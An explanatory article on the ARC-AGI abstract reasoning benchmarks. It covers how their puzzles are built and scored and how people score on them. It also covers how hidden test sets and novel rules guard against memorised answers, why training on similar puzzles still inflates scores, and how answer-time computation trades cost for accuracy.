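# Accuracy and cost per task on abstract reasoning benchmarks, solved and unsolved

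## What abstract reasoning benchmarks ask and how they are scored

Abstract reasoning benchmarks are sets of puzzles that test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it. The best known are the three ARC-AGI tests, which date from 2019, 2025 and 2026. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the first. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, maintains the series, runs yearly competitions and keeps a public leaderboard. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, and an average person solves roughly two-thirds of them. AI systems failed most of them until late 2024.

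Much of the progress since then has come from systems that do more computing after they receive the puzzle. That computing costs from a few cents to thousands of dollars per puzzle, so the leaderboard plots each system's score against its cost per task. The ranking of the systems depends on how much weight the reader gives to score and to cost.

### A puzzle and its scoring

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 opens with a few demonstration pairs. Each pair consists of an input grid of coloured cells and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to build the matching output. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a miniature example with three demonstration pairs, of which two are enough to see the rule. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 for an empty cell:

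```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
1 0  →  1 1          0 0  →  4 4          0 0  →  ?
0 0     1 1          4 0     4 4          0 8
```

The rule is to fill the grid with whatever colour appears in it, so the answer is a two-by-two grid of 8s. The demonstrations' input grids have no coloured cells in the right-hand column, and neither demonstration contains an 8, so a solver that copied the output of the most similar example would get it wrong.

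Real tasks are bigger. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, with a median size of about nine by ten and an average of 3.3 demonstrations per task. In one task, the solver has to extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the solver has to count the shapes and pick the most common one.

Scoring is all or nothing. The solver must choose the height and width of the output grid and get every cell right, for every test input in the task. An answer of three 8s and a 0 would score zero on the miniature puzzle. The data repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2*, allows people and machines two attempts at each test input (Chollet's original rules allowed three). ARC Prize (2025), in the post that launched ARC-AGI-2, explained that some tasks are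 deliberately ambiguous and need two guesses, and that the second attempt also covers mistakes in the data. Random guessing hardly helps, since there are 10<sup>90</sup> ways to colour a nine-by-ten grid. The final score is the share of tasks solved. On a set of 120 tasks, each task adds about 0.8 of a percentage point, so a one-point lead can reflect a single task.

Scoring covers only the grid a solver submits, not the rule used to produce it, so a correct grid may come from a rule other than the one the puzzle's designer intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) centrally criticizes most AI studies for reporting accuracy and assuming that it is a good proxy for the underlying competence. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a system that produced the correct grid on ARC-AGI-1 can apply the same rule to closely related inputs.

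### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

The format follows from Chollet's argument about what intelligence is. AI researchers had mostly measured skill, such as how well a program plays chess. Chollet objected that developers can raise a system's skill without making it any better at handling something new, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by adding training data. Given unlimited examples, a lookup table that matches each situation to the nearest stored one would master any video game, but it would be useless at the next game. Chollet's real-life example was OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game DotA 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

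Chess skill in a person is good evidence of general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player had to learn it. The same inference fails for a machine that came by the skill some other way. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The formal definition draws on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. In outline, each task contributes the expected value of

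(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it encounters while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system or its developers could have prepared for. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at the same task, the one that needed fewer examples is more intelligent.

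The puzzles are designed to keep the terms in that fraction's denominator small and equal for everyone. They rely only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, ideas that people seem to have innately or nearly so: objects hold together and persist, agents pursue goals, small collections have a number, and shapes can be symmetrical or sit inside one another. No task needs words, facts or pictures of real things. *PotARCin* equates experience with the handful of demonstrations and skill with the rule. Each task has its own rule, and the evaluation tasks are supposed to be new to both the developer and the system. This novelty is also the main defence against memorised answers.

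Chollet's fraction measures efficiency in terms of information, not money. The 2019 paper mentions computation, time, energy and risk only as other things one might choose to economise on. ARC Prize began publishing cost beside every score with ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It reasoned that cost is the easiest quantity to compare between people and machines, and that brute-force search would eventually solve the puzzles if nobody counted the resources. Cost per task is only a stand-in for the efficiency Chollet defined, because a system can be very cheap to run on a puzzle after training on millions of similar ones.

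Chollet also acknowledged that nobody had shown that success on the test predicts success at anything else, and wrote that the larger hopes for it "may well prove fully incorrect".

### The data sets, and how people do on them

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, give the sizes of the ARC-AGI-1 sets, and ARC Prize's launch post gives those of ARC-AGI-2:

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Use |
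|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Practice and training |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Official scores of commercial models |
| Fully private | 100 | 120 | Final competition scores |

The semi-private set exists because companies such as OpenAI and Google run their best models on their own servers. To test one, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles over the internet, and the company could in principle keep them. The fully private set stays on the competition machines, where entrants' programs run offline. According to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports record scores only from these two hidden sets. In ARC-AGI-2, the three evaluation sets are equally hard for people to within a percentage point. The ARC-AGI-1 sets were not calibrated this way, and the public evaluation tasks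 have turned out easier than the private ones, so scores from different sets are not strictly comparable.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but has harder rules. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks use a single transformation, such as "objects fall down". An ARC-AGI-2 task may combine several rules, chain steps so that each depends on the result of the last, or define a symbol that applies only within that task. In one example, the key is a set of coloured rectangles with holes, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, gives average human solving times of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2, although the human study that Chollet and colleagues describe found an average of 2.7 minutes (162 seconds) for ARC-AGI-2.

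Estimates of human accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 vary more than the single "human" point on a chart suggests. Two people who were not typical of the general public scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, and together solved every task. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public tasks and found average scores of 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set.

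For ARC-AGI-2 the foundation ran its own study, with 407 people who worked in a conference room for a fee plus $5 per correct task. The results yield several averages:

- 62% of all attempts at a test input succeeded, but this includes many candidate puzzles that never made it into the benchmark.
- After selection, the figure was 66% across all attempted test inputs, or 75% when the team grouped the results by task.
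- The launch post gave 60%, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, repeats.

A puzzle counted as attempted if a participant viewed it for more than five seconds. Skipping it after that counted as a failure, which probably lowers all of these numbers.

ARC Prize also reports a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 for a "human panel". This score results from how the team picked the tasks. Between two and ten people tried each candidate task, and the team kept it for the evaluation sets only if at least two of them solved it. The 100% is not any one person's score, and the average session covered only about 26 test inputs. An AI system that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 therefore does better than the average participant by most of these measures, but it still fails three in ten tasks, each of which at least two ordinary people solved.

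ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. A player's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people.

### Tokens, reasoning models and effort

Most of the systems on the leaderboard are language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. The models usually receive a grid puzzle as rows of digits. Companies charge by the token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at $2 and $10.

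Older language models began their answer at once, but developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps first. On a grid puzzle, a reasoning model may propose a rule, try it on the demonstrations, find a cell that does not fit and start again. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers found in 2022 that language models reasoned better when a prompt led them through intermediate steps, and OpenAI later built the idea into a model called o1. The chain counts as output, so the customer pays for it. At $40 per million tokens, 5,000 tokens of reasoning on a puzzle cost 20 cents, and 50,000 cost $2. The computation a system uses while working on a task, rather than during training, is called test-time compute.

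Many models now have a reasoning effort setting, such as low, medium, high or max, that controls how long they reason. Leaderboards include the setting in the model's name, as in "Opus 4.6 (Max)" or "GPT 5.4 (High)", and one model can appear several times with different scores and costs.

### What "solved" can mean

One sense of "solved" is matching human performance, but whether a model does so depends on the people it is compared with. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, scored 76% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with far more computing. Both scores are above the 64.2% that LeGris and Vong measured for people on the public evaluation set, but below those of the two private testers.

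A prize threshold is more definite, if also more arbitrary. ARC Prize set its threshold at 85% on the fully private set, within the competition's limits on time and hardware. o3's 88% did not win the Grand Prize because it came from the semi-private set, after that year's contest had closed. Nobody reached the threshold in 2024 or 2025. On 4 December 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed it on ARC-AGI-2. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the top score as 91.25%, by Yi-Chia Chen with the Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, whose system ran offline on open-source AI. The award alone would not have proved that anyone had passed 85%, because under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the final year's Grand Prize was to go to the top score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*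 sets the threshold for the interactive games at 100%, and nobody has won that prize yet.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score near the top. The gaps between them then depend on a few odd puzzles, and the test no longer ranks them. *PotARCin* described ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated in September 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the December results, says the same of ARC-AGI-2. Neither judgement establishes whether the systems found the intended rules.

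Whether any of these holds can depend on the budget. In late 2024, o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 88% at a cost that Chollet and colleagues estimated at $20,000 per task. Entrants in the 2025 competition had about $50 worth of computing for 240 tasks, or roughly 21 cents per task. AI took two years after o3's result to pass 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 within the competition's limits.

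## How the tasks resist memorisation, and how training still reaches them

If a puzzle's rule is already familiar to a model, a correct grid does not show that the model can learn unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI's designers have therefore added several defences against memorised answers. These work well against a model that stores and repeats solutions, but less well against one that has practised on a vast number of similar puzzles. In January 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation asserted that this was happening with the leading models.

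### A new rule for every task

Since each task has its own rule, memorising the answer to one does not help with the next. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that some ARC-AGI-1 tasks were simple enough to overlap with patterns found elsewhere. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared the qualifying tasks side by side and flagged any two that a single program would probably solve. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a numerical version of this check for games, in which the developers compare the length of one program that solves two games with the combined length of a separate program for each. If the joint program is at least 50% shorter, the games are probably too similar.

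A new rule can be made of familiar parts, because all the puzzles draw on the same small stock of Core Knowledge. A model trained to extend a line until it hits an obstacle is better prepared for a task in which the line bounces off the obstacle, even though the two tasks have different rules and unrelated answers.

### Hidden test sets

The hidden sets stop a developer from simply training on the answers. ARC Prize has also recruited outside academics to audit its testing, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a co-author of *PotARCin*. Five AI companies help fund the foundation, which states that donations do not influence scores.

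Scores can leak information about tasks that are kept secret. All four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores based on them. An entrant who adds a routine for symmetrical patterns and sees the score rise by two points has learned something about the hidden tasks. Over thousands of submissions, programs can end up fitting those 100 tasks in particular. During the 2025 competition, which used ARC-AGI-2, entrants saw only their scores on the semi-private tasks.

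### Less room for brute force

Brute-force program search needs no insight into a puzzle. A programmer writes a library of basic operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring an object, and the computer tries combinations of these until one turns every demonstration's input into its output. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks this way. Together, the entries solved 49%, mostly with variations on the same technique.

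When ARC Prize assembled the evaluation sets for ARC-AGI-2, it removed every task that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest. The 2020 winner, known as Icecuber, scores 17% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on that of ARC-AGI-2. That drop is weak evidence that the filter worked, because OpenAI's o3 at medium effort also fell, from 53% to 3%, on the same two sets, and Chollet and colleagues treat any score below 5% as noise. The filter also removed only tasks that the search programs of 2020 could solve. A newer system can use a language model to suggest promising programs, so it has far fewer to try.

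ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine rules, which is a more general obstacle to blind search. With a library of 100 operations, there are 100 candidates for a one-step rule and 100 million for a four-step one. Rules can also depend on context. For example, a solver may have to stack shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline. In tasks with chained steps, the solver also has to work through the steps in order.

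Reasoning models work through steps in order by writing them out. In May 2025 no model in Chollet and colleagues' comparison scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private set at max effort, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Combining rules defeats a system that has to list every possibility, but offers less protection against one that already knows the individual rules and can put them together when asked, though that is arguably close to the ability the designers wanted to measure.

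### Sets of equal difficulty

Calibration can reveal memorisation but does not prevent it. People find the three evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2 equally hard, so ARC Prize (2025) reasoned that scores on them should be directly comparable unless a system has overfitted, meaning that it has learned the peculiarities of particular tasks instead of something that carries over to new ones. A model that does much better on the public set than on the others has probably seen the public tasks.

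Small gaps between public and semi-private scores are hard to interpret, however. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set for a solver that used OpenAI's models. With 120 tasks in each set, the difference is about four tasks. Land suggests that some of it may be a real loss on unseen tasks. But the official test also ran without the solver's tools, which were disabled because OpenAI retained no data from the run, and it took place during a period of failures in OpenAI's service. Claude Opus 5 shows a similar gap. At max effort, it failed six of the 120 public tasks in ARC Prize's task-by-task results, a pass rate of 95%, compared with 90.4% on the semi-private set. With so few tasks, chance alone could produce that difference.

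Training on thousands of puzzles of the same general kind raises public and hidden scores together, so comparing them does not reveal it. Designing the two sets to be similar makes such training more effective, because puzzles that resemble the public tasks also resemble the hidden ones.

### How training reaches a test that nobody leaked

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates two kinds of contamination. In test-data contamination, the training data include the test questions or near-copies of them, so the model can recall the answers. In task contamination, the training data contain only other questions of the same type. In the paper's example, a model that has seen three school-level maths word problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. Hiding the test set protects against recalled answers,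 but the model may still have trained on similar questions.

The simplest form of practice is to train on the public tasks. In the ARC-AGI-2 data repository, Chollet and colleagues allow developers to train models on the 1,000 public training tasks. Chollet noted when announcing o3's result that OpenAI had trained the model on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1 (reproduced in Willison, 2024). *PotARCin* cites a similar report about Claude Opus 4.6 and says other leading models have probably had the same exposure.

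Developers can generate more puzzles than the public sets contain. Researchers have written programs that produce new examples of each of the 400 rules in the ARC-AGI-1 training set. One such collection, ARC-GEN, has about 250 pairs per task, or some 100,000 in total. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that NVARC, the team that won that year's competition with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, used synthetic data heavily. NVARC's system also kept training during the test, so the synthetic puzzles do not account for the whole score.

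Reinforcement learning can take this much further. A model attempts a problem many times, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. Grid puzzles suit the method because a program can check an answer instantly. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents new puzzles in the ARC format and tries to solve them. A checker throws out the wrong solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to the right ones. The improved model then repeats the loop.

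The loop can produce millions of puzzles, enough that a hidden task is likely to closely resemble one in the training data. For example, a hidden task might require filling the grid with the colour of the largest object. A model may never have trained on that rule, but if it has trained on filling grids with the most common colour and on recolouring the largest object, it has little left to work out. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it cannot tell whether companies did it deliberately.

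### The colour code, and what happens when the symbols change

The foundation's main evidence is an excerpt from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Human solvers see coloured grids, but the model received digits, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours match the ones ARC-AGI assigns to those digits.

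The model had almost certainly met ARC material in training, since a lucky guess is improbable. But the colour code is public, and a model could learn it from a web page about ARC-AGI without practising on any puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* acknowledges that it is unknown how much this exposure helped.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* reports a small experiment in which the researchers replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol but kept the rules the same. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at medium effort twice on each version of the public evaluation sets. On ARC-AGI-1, its scores fell from 77% and 81% with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, they fell from 22.5% and 23.5% to 16.8% and 13.5%.

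The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits. They had also noticed models treating the digits as numbers. In one puzzle from a related test, where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by the numerical value of their colour. Another explanation for the drop is that a model may handle rows of digits better than rows of punctuation because rows of digits are common in text and code. The experiment could also miss much of the contamination, since a model that had practised the rules would keep that advantage after the swap. GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score and two-thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score, so most of its performance did not depend on the familiar digits.

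The opposite approach is to keep the digits and write new rules. The team behind *PotARCin* made 50 tasks by hand, a set it calls P-ARC, and compared five models on these and on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. The models had one attempt at each grid, mostly at low reasoning effort, and the scores pool two runs:

| Model | Public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | New P-ARC tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% |
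| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% |

Part of the drop may come from differences in difficulty rather than contamination. The team judges P-ARC to be harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2, but has not formally studied human solvers. The spread between models is more informative. Three models that scored within five points of each other on the public tasks were 33 points apart on the new ones. Differences in exposure could explain that, but so could differences in effort, as Claude used roughly twice as many tokens on P-ARC as Gemini or GPT-5.4 did. The team has since published the tasks and the programs that generate more of them, so future models can train on P-ARC too.

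### Public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the foundation's official test software. The model's official score, on the semi-private games, was 7.8%. On a calibrated benchmark, a proportional gap this large would be a strong sign that the model had trained on the public games.

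ARC-AGI-3 is not calibrated in that way. The foundation deliberately made the 25 public games easier for both people and AI, and gave the 55 semi-private games a wider range of mechanics with little overlap. A model with no exposure to either set should therefore do better on the public games. Separating difficulty from contamination would require knowing how far human scores fall between the same two sets. Without that comparison, the 5.5-point gap is very weak evidence about contamination.

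The foundation accepted this loss because making the hidden games different from the public ones reduces the value of practising on the public set, which matched sets would not do. To show how little a public score proves, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### The Witness games

Guanghan Ning's benchmark, Witness, is a different kind of check because its private set of interactive puzzle games was designed outside the foundation. If a model does better on ARC-AGI-3 because its general reasoning has improved, it should also do better on Witness.

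Claude Opus 5 was a natural test case because it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, nearly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and Anthropic had developed it after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Its gain over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

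In one game with common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules less familiarly, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considered this pattern consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, but added that Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. Anthropic has not explained the gain, which ARC Prize attributes to stronger logical reasoning.

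Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may be a poor test of novelty and that a bad result on one unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scored far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

The two gains are also difficult to compare directly because the ARC-AGI-3 score squares a player's efficiency. A model that halves its number of moves on a level can quadruple its score there, but the same improvement may look smaller on a test with a different scoring rule. The Witness results make it plausible that Opus 5 benefited from practice aimed at games like those in ARC-AGI-3. They do not measure that benefit, and they are evidence against it explaining the whole gain.

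Ning expects the narrow gains to spread. In coding, developers first trained their models to do well on a few prominent benchmarks, then on harder and more varied ones, which produced today's coding agents. Progress on abstract puzzles may follow the same course.

### Learning the format or knowing the answers

Learning a benchmark's format is different from knowing the answers to new tasks. The history of ARC-AGI-1 suggests that exposure to public tasks is not enough for a high score. Its public tasks had been online since 2019, yet by Chollet's account GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. In the statement that mentioned o3's training on public tasks, Chollet also credited it with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

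Some tasks can be solved without any prior training. CompressARC, a tiny neural network that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, scores 20% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

But the reply is a better defence of the score than of its usual interpretation. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides skill by experience, and a million practice puzzles are a great deal of experience. Two models can solve the same hidden tasks without having seen the answers, even if one needed far more preparation. How much it helps to know "the format" also depends on what that term includes. Knowing that digits stand for colours reveals almost nothing about a hidden rule, whereas having practised most of the rules a puzzle designer is likely to think of reveals a lot. Outsiders cannot tell from a score where a model falls between these two cases.

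The foundation has become stricter about training for its benchmarks. It published the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks for developers to use, but for ARC-AGI-3 it classes training on synthetic lookalikes of the games as "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to discount it. It can refuse to use software written specially for the games, but it has no comparable way to inspect what a commercial model was trained on.

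Hidden games that differ from the public ones have not kept scores low for long either. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Recall of the public games could hardly produce these scores. Broad practice on similar games or a real advance in reasoning might have contributed. ARC Prize regards the results as meaningful progress towards generalisation.

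Epoch AI keeps even the format of its *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) secret. The benchmark consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and the model must find the single best move in each. Epoch AI does not reveal which game it is, so developers have nothing to imitate. For the same reason, it withholds the prompt, the positions and the models' transcripts, so outsiders cannot check the puzzles.

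## How computation at answer time buys accuracy

A system that cannot recall the answer to a puzzle has to search for it after receiving the puzzle. The cost of solving therefore moves from training, which the developer pays for once, to answering, which adds a cost for every puzzle.

### Why an unfamiliar rule takes a search

Chollet made this argument in December 2024, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. He describes a language model as a store of small programs absorbed from human writing. Given a prompt, the model retrieves the program that fits best and applies it to the input. Training on more text enlarges the store, but a puzzle with a new rule needs a program that is not yet in the store. The solver has to build one from stored pieces, without knowing beforehand which combination will fit the demonstrations. In Chollet's view, o3 did this by exploring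 many chains of reasoning and backtracking from those that failed, so a single puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens.

Chollet said he was guessing at how o3 worked internally. The wider argument does not depend on that guess, but it must account for what the solver already knows, which affects the size of the search. For a four-step rule with 100 possible operations at each step, a blind search has 100 million candidates, but a model whose training narrows each step to five plausible operations has only 625. Practice on similar puzzles thus moves some of the search into training, which cost per task does not include. *ARC Prize 2025* likewise observes that current models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge of the domain.

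Researchers use the term test-time scaling for adding computation at answer time. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, caution against treating it as a single quantity, since two systems can use the same amount of computation differently and fail in different ways. On grid puzzles, systems have lengthened a single chain of reasoning, drawn many samples and picked one, written and revised programs, and trained a network on the puzzle itself.

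### Longer chains of reasoning

At a higher effort setting, a model usually writes more, which lets it propose more rules and try them on the demonstrations. Some of the extra writing is wasted. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

On harder puzzles, longer reasoning can improve accuracy. When ARC Prize tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored 41% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium. The smaller o4-mini rose from 21% to 41%. But the gains typically level off as reasoning time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots each model's results at different effort settings.

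One likely reason is that a single chain leaves the model no alternative if it starts from a wrong idea about the puzzle. Hariri and colleagues point out that the model can then recover only by revising that chain. Starting several chains separately gives the solver other ideas to fall back on.

### Many attempts with a perfect checker

The value of repeated attempts is easiest to calculate if a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. Let p be the probability that one attempt solves a task. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

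pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose that half the tasks in a test have p = 0.3 and the other half have p = 0.001. The score is the average of pass@k over the two halves:

| Attempts per task | Tasks with p = 0.3 | Tasks with p = 0.001 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 6 | 88% | 0.6% | 44% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 64% | 82% |

Making 1,024 attempts per task instead of 6 costs 171 times as much and raises the score from 44% to 82%. Half of the extra money goes to the easier tasks, most of which were already solved after six attempts. A checker can avoid most of that waste by stopping the search at the first correct answer. With a limit of 1,024, the solver would then average about 322 attempts per task, more than 99% of them on the hard tasks.

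With only two levels of difficulty, the score rises in two separate bursts, but a wider spread of difficulty makes the rise smoother. An example is a test with five equal groups of tasks, where p is 0.3 in the first group and ten times smaller in each group after that. One attempt per task solves 7% of this test, 10 attempts solve 25%, 100 solve 45%, 1,000 solve 65% and 10,000 solve 84%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds nearly 20 points because it is enough to solve roughly one more group. This looks like steady progress on a chart with a logarithmic cost scale, although every 20 points cost ten times as much as the previous 20.

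Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out a general condition for slow, regular gains of this kind. On any single task, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially as k grows, which they confirmed on 128 mathematics problems. Averaged over a whole test, the share of unsolved tasks can fall much more slowly, in proportion to k<sup>−b</sup> for some constant b. They proved that this happens for large k when, and essentially only when, the density of very hard tasks is proportional to p<sup>b−1</sup> near p = 0, where p is the chance that a single attempt solves the task. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share in half.

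When b is below 1, the hardest tasks can use up any budget. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show in *More Bang for the Buck* that the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is then infinite, so a solver that stays on each task until it succeeds will eventually get stuck. They propose giving every task one attempt, removing those whose answers the checker accepts, and repeating with the rest. They prove that no other way of allotting independent attempts solves more tasks on the same budget.

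All of this assumes that p is above zero. If a model never produces the right rule, pass@k stays at zero for any k.

### Choosing without the answer key

On a real test, only the scorer has a perfect checker. The solver has to choose what to submit, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, therefore split accuracy into two factors:

accuracy = P(some candidate is correct) × P(the solver submits a correct one, given that some candidate is correct)

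More samples raise the first factor. The second depends on the method of selection, and it can fall as the pile of candidates grows.

The cheapest method is a vote, in which the solver submits its most common answer. Voting works when correct samples agree and wrong ones mostly differ from each other. That is often a fair assumption for grid puzzles, because two unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce the same grid. But a natural misreading of the rule will produce the same wrong grid every time. Suppose that 30% of a model's samples are right, 40% share one misreading, and the rest are scattered. A vote among 100 samples is then right only about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right.

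ARC-AGI's two attempts reduce this problem because the solver can submit the two most common grids, and the correct one is second here. They do not help when correct answers are rare. A task with p = 0.001 yields about one correct grid in 1,024 samples, and a vote will nearly always discard it. In the earlier example, voting would leave the score at around 50% even if it got every easier task right, while a perfect checker would raise it to 82%.

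*Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) reports that, on its hardest problems, the winning answer often had less than half the votes. It also examined 115,200 samples from six models and found that the 9.5% that ended wrong or never settled on an answer used a disproportionate share of the computing. Voting also discards partly correct reasoning along with the wrong final answer, according to *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026). A model could read all the samples and combine their good parts, but the text grows with every sample, and models handle very long inputs less well.

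Checking candidates against known examples avoids some of these problems. Yang and colleagues tried this on competitive programming, where each task comes with a few public examples that play a similar role to demonstration pairs. Five inexpensive models each generated three candidate programs for each of 100 tasks. When the same model read its candidates and chose one, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. Choosing from the same candidates by the number of public examples passed gave 453 correct submissions and cost between 12% and 49% less, because it required no judge. On mathematics problems, which had no examples to run, judging with a fallback rule for failed choices produced 186 correct submissions out of 292, compared with 182 for voting, a gain that hardly justified the judge's cost.

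Extra attempts also do not always make a cheap model competitive with a better one. In the same experiments, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score on the mathematics problems rose from 77% to 87% when extra attempts raised its cost from 5 cents to 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% with one attempt per problem, at a cost of 10 cents each.

### o3-preview in December 2024

The best-known demonstration of sampling on ARC-AGI is now mainly of historical interest. ARC Prize tested the preview version of o3 with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024:

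| Set (ARC-AGI-1) | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

On the semi-private set, both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run cost more because it used about 170 times as many samples. The extra samples cut the share of unsolved tasks roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, and raised the cost to thousands of dollars per task.

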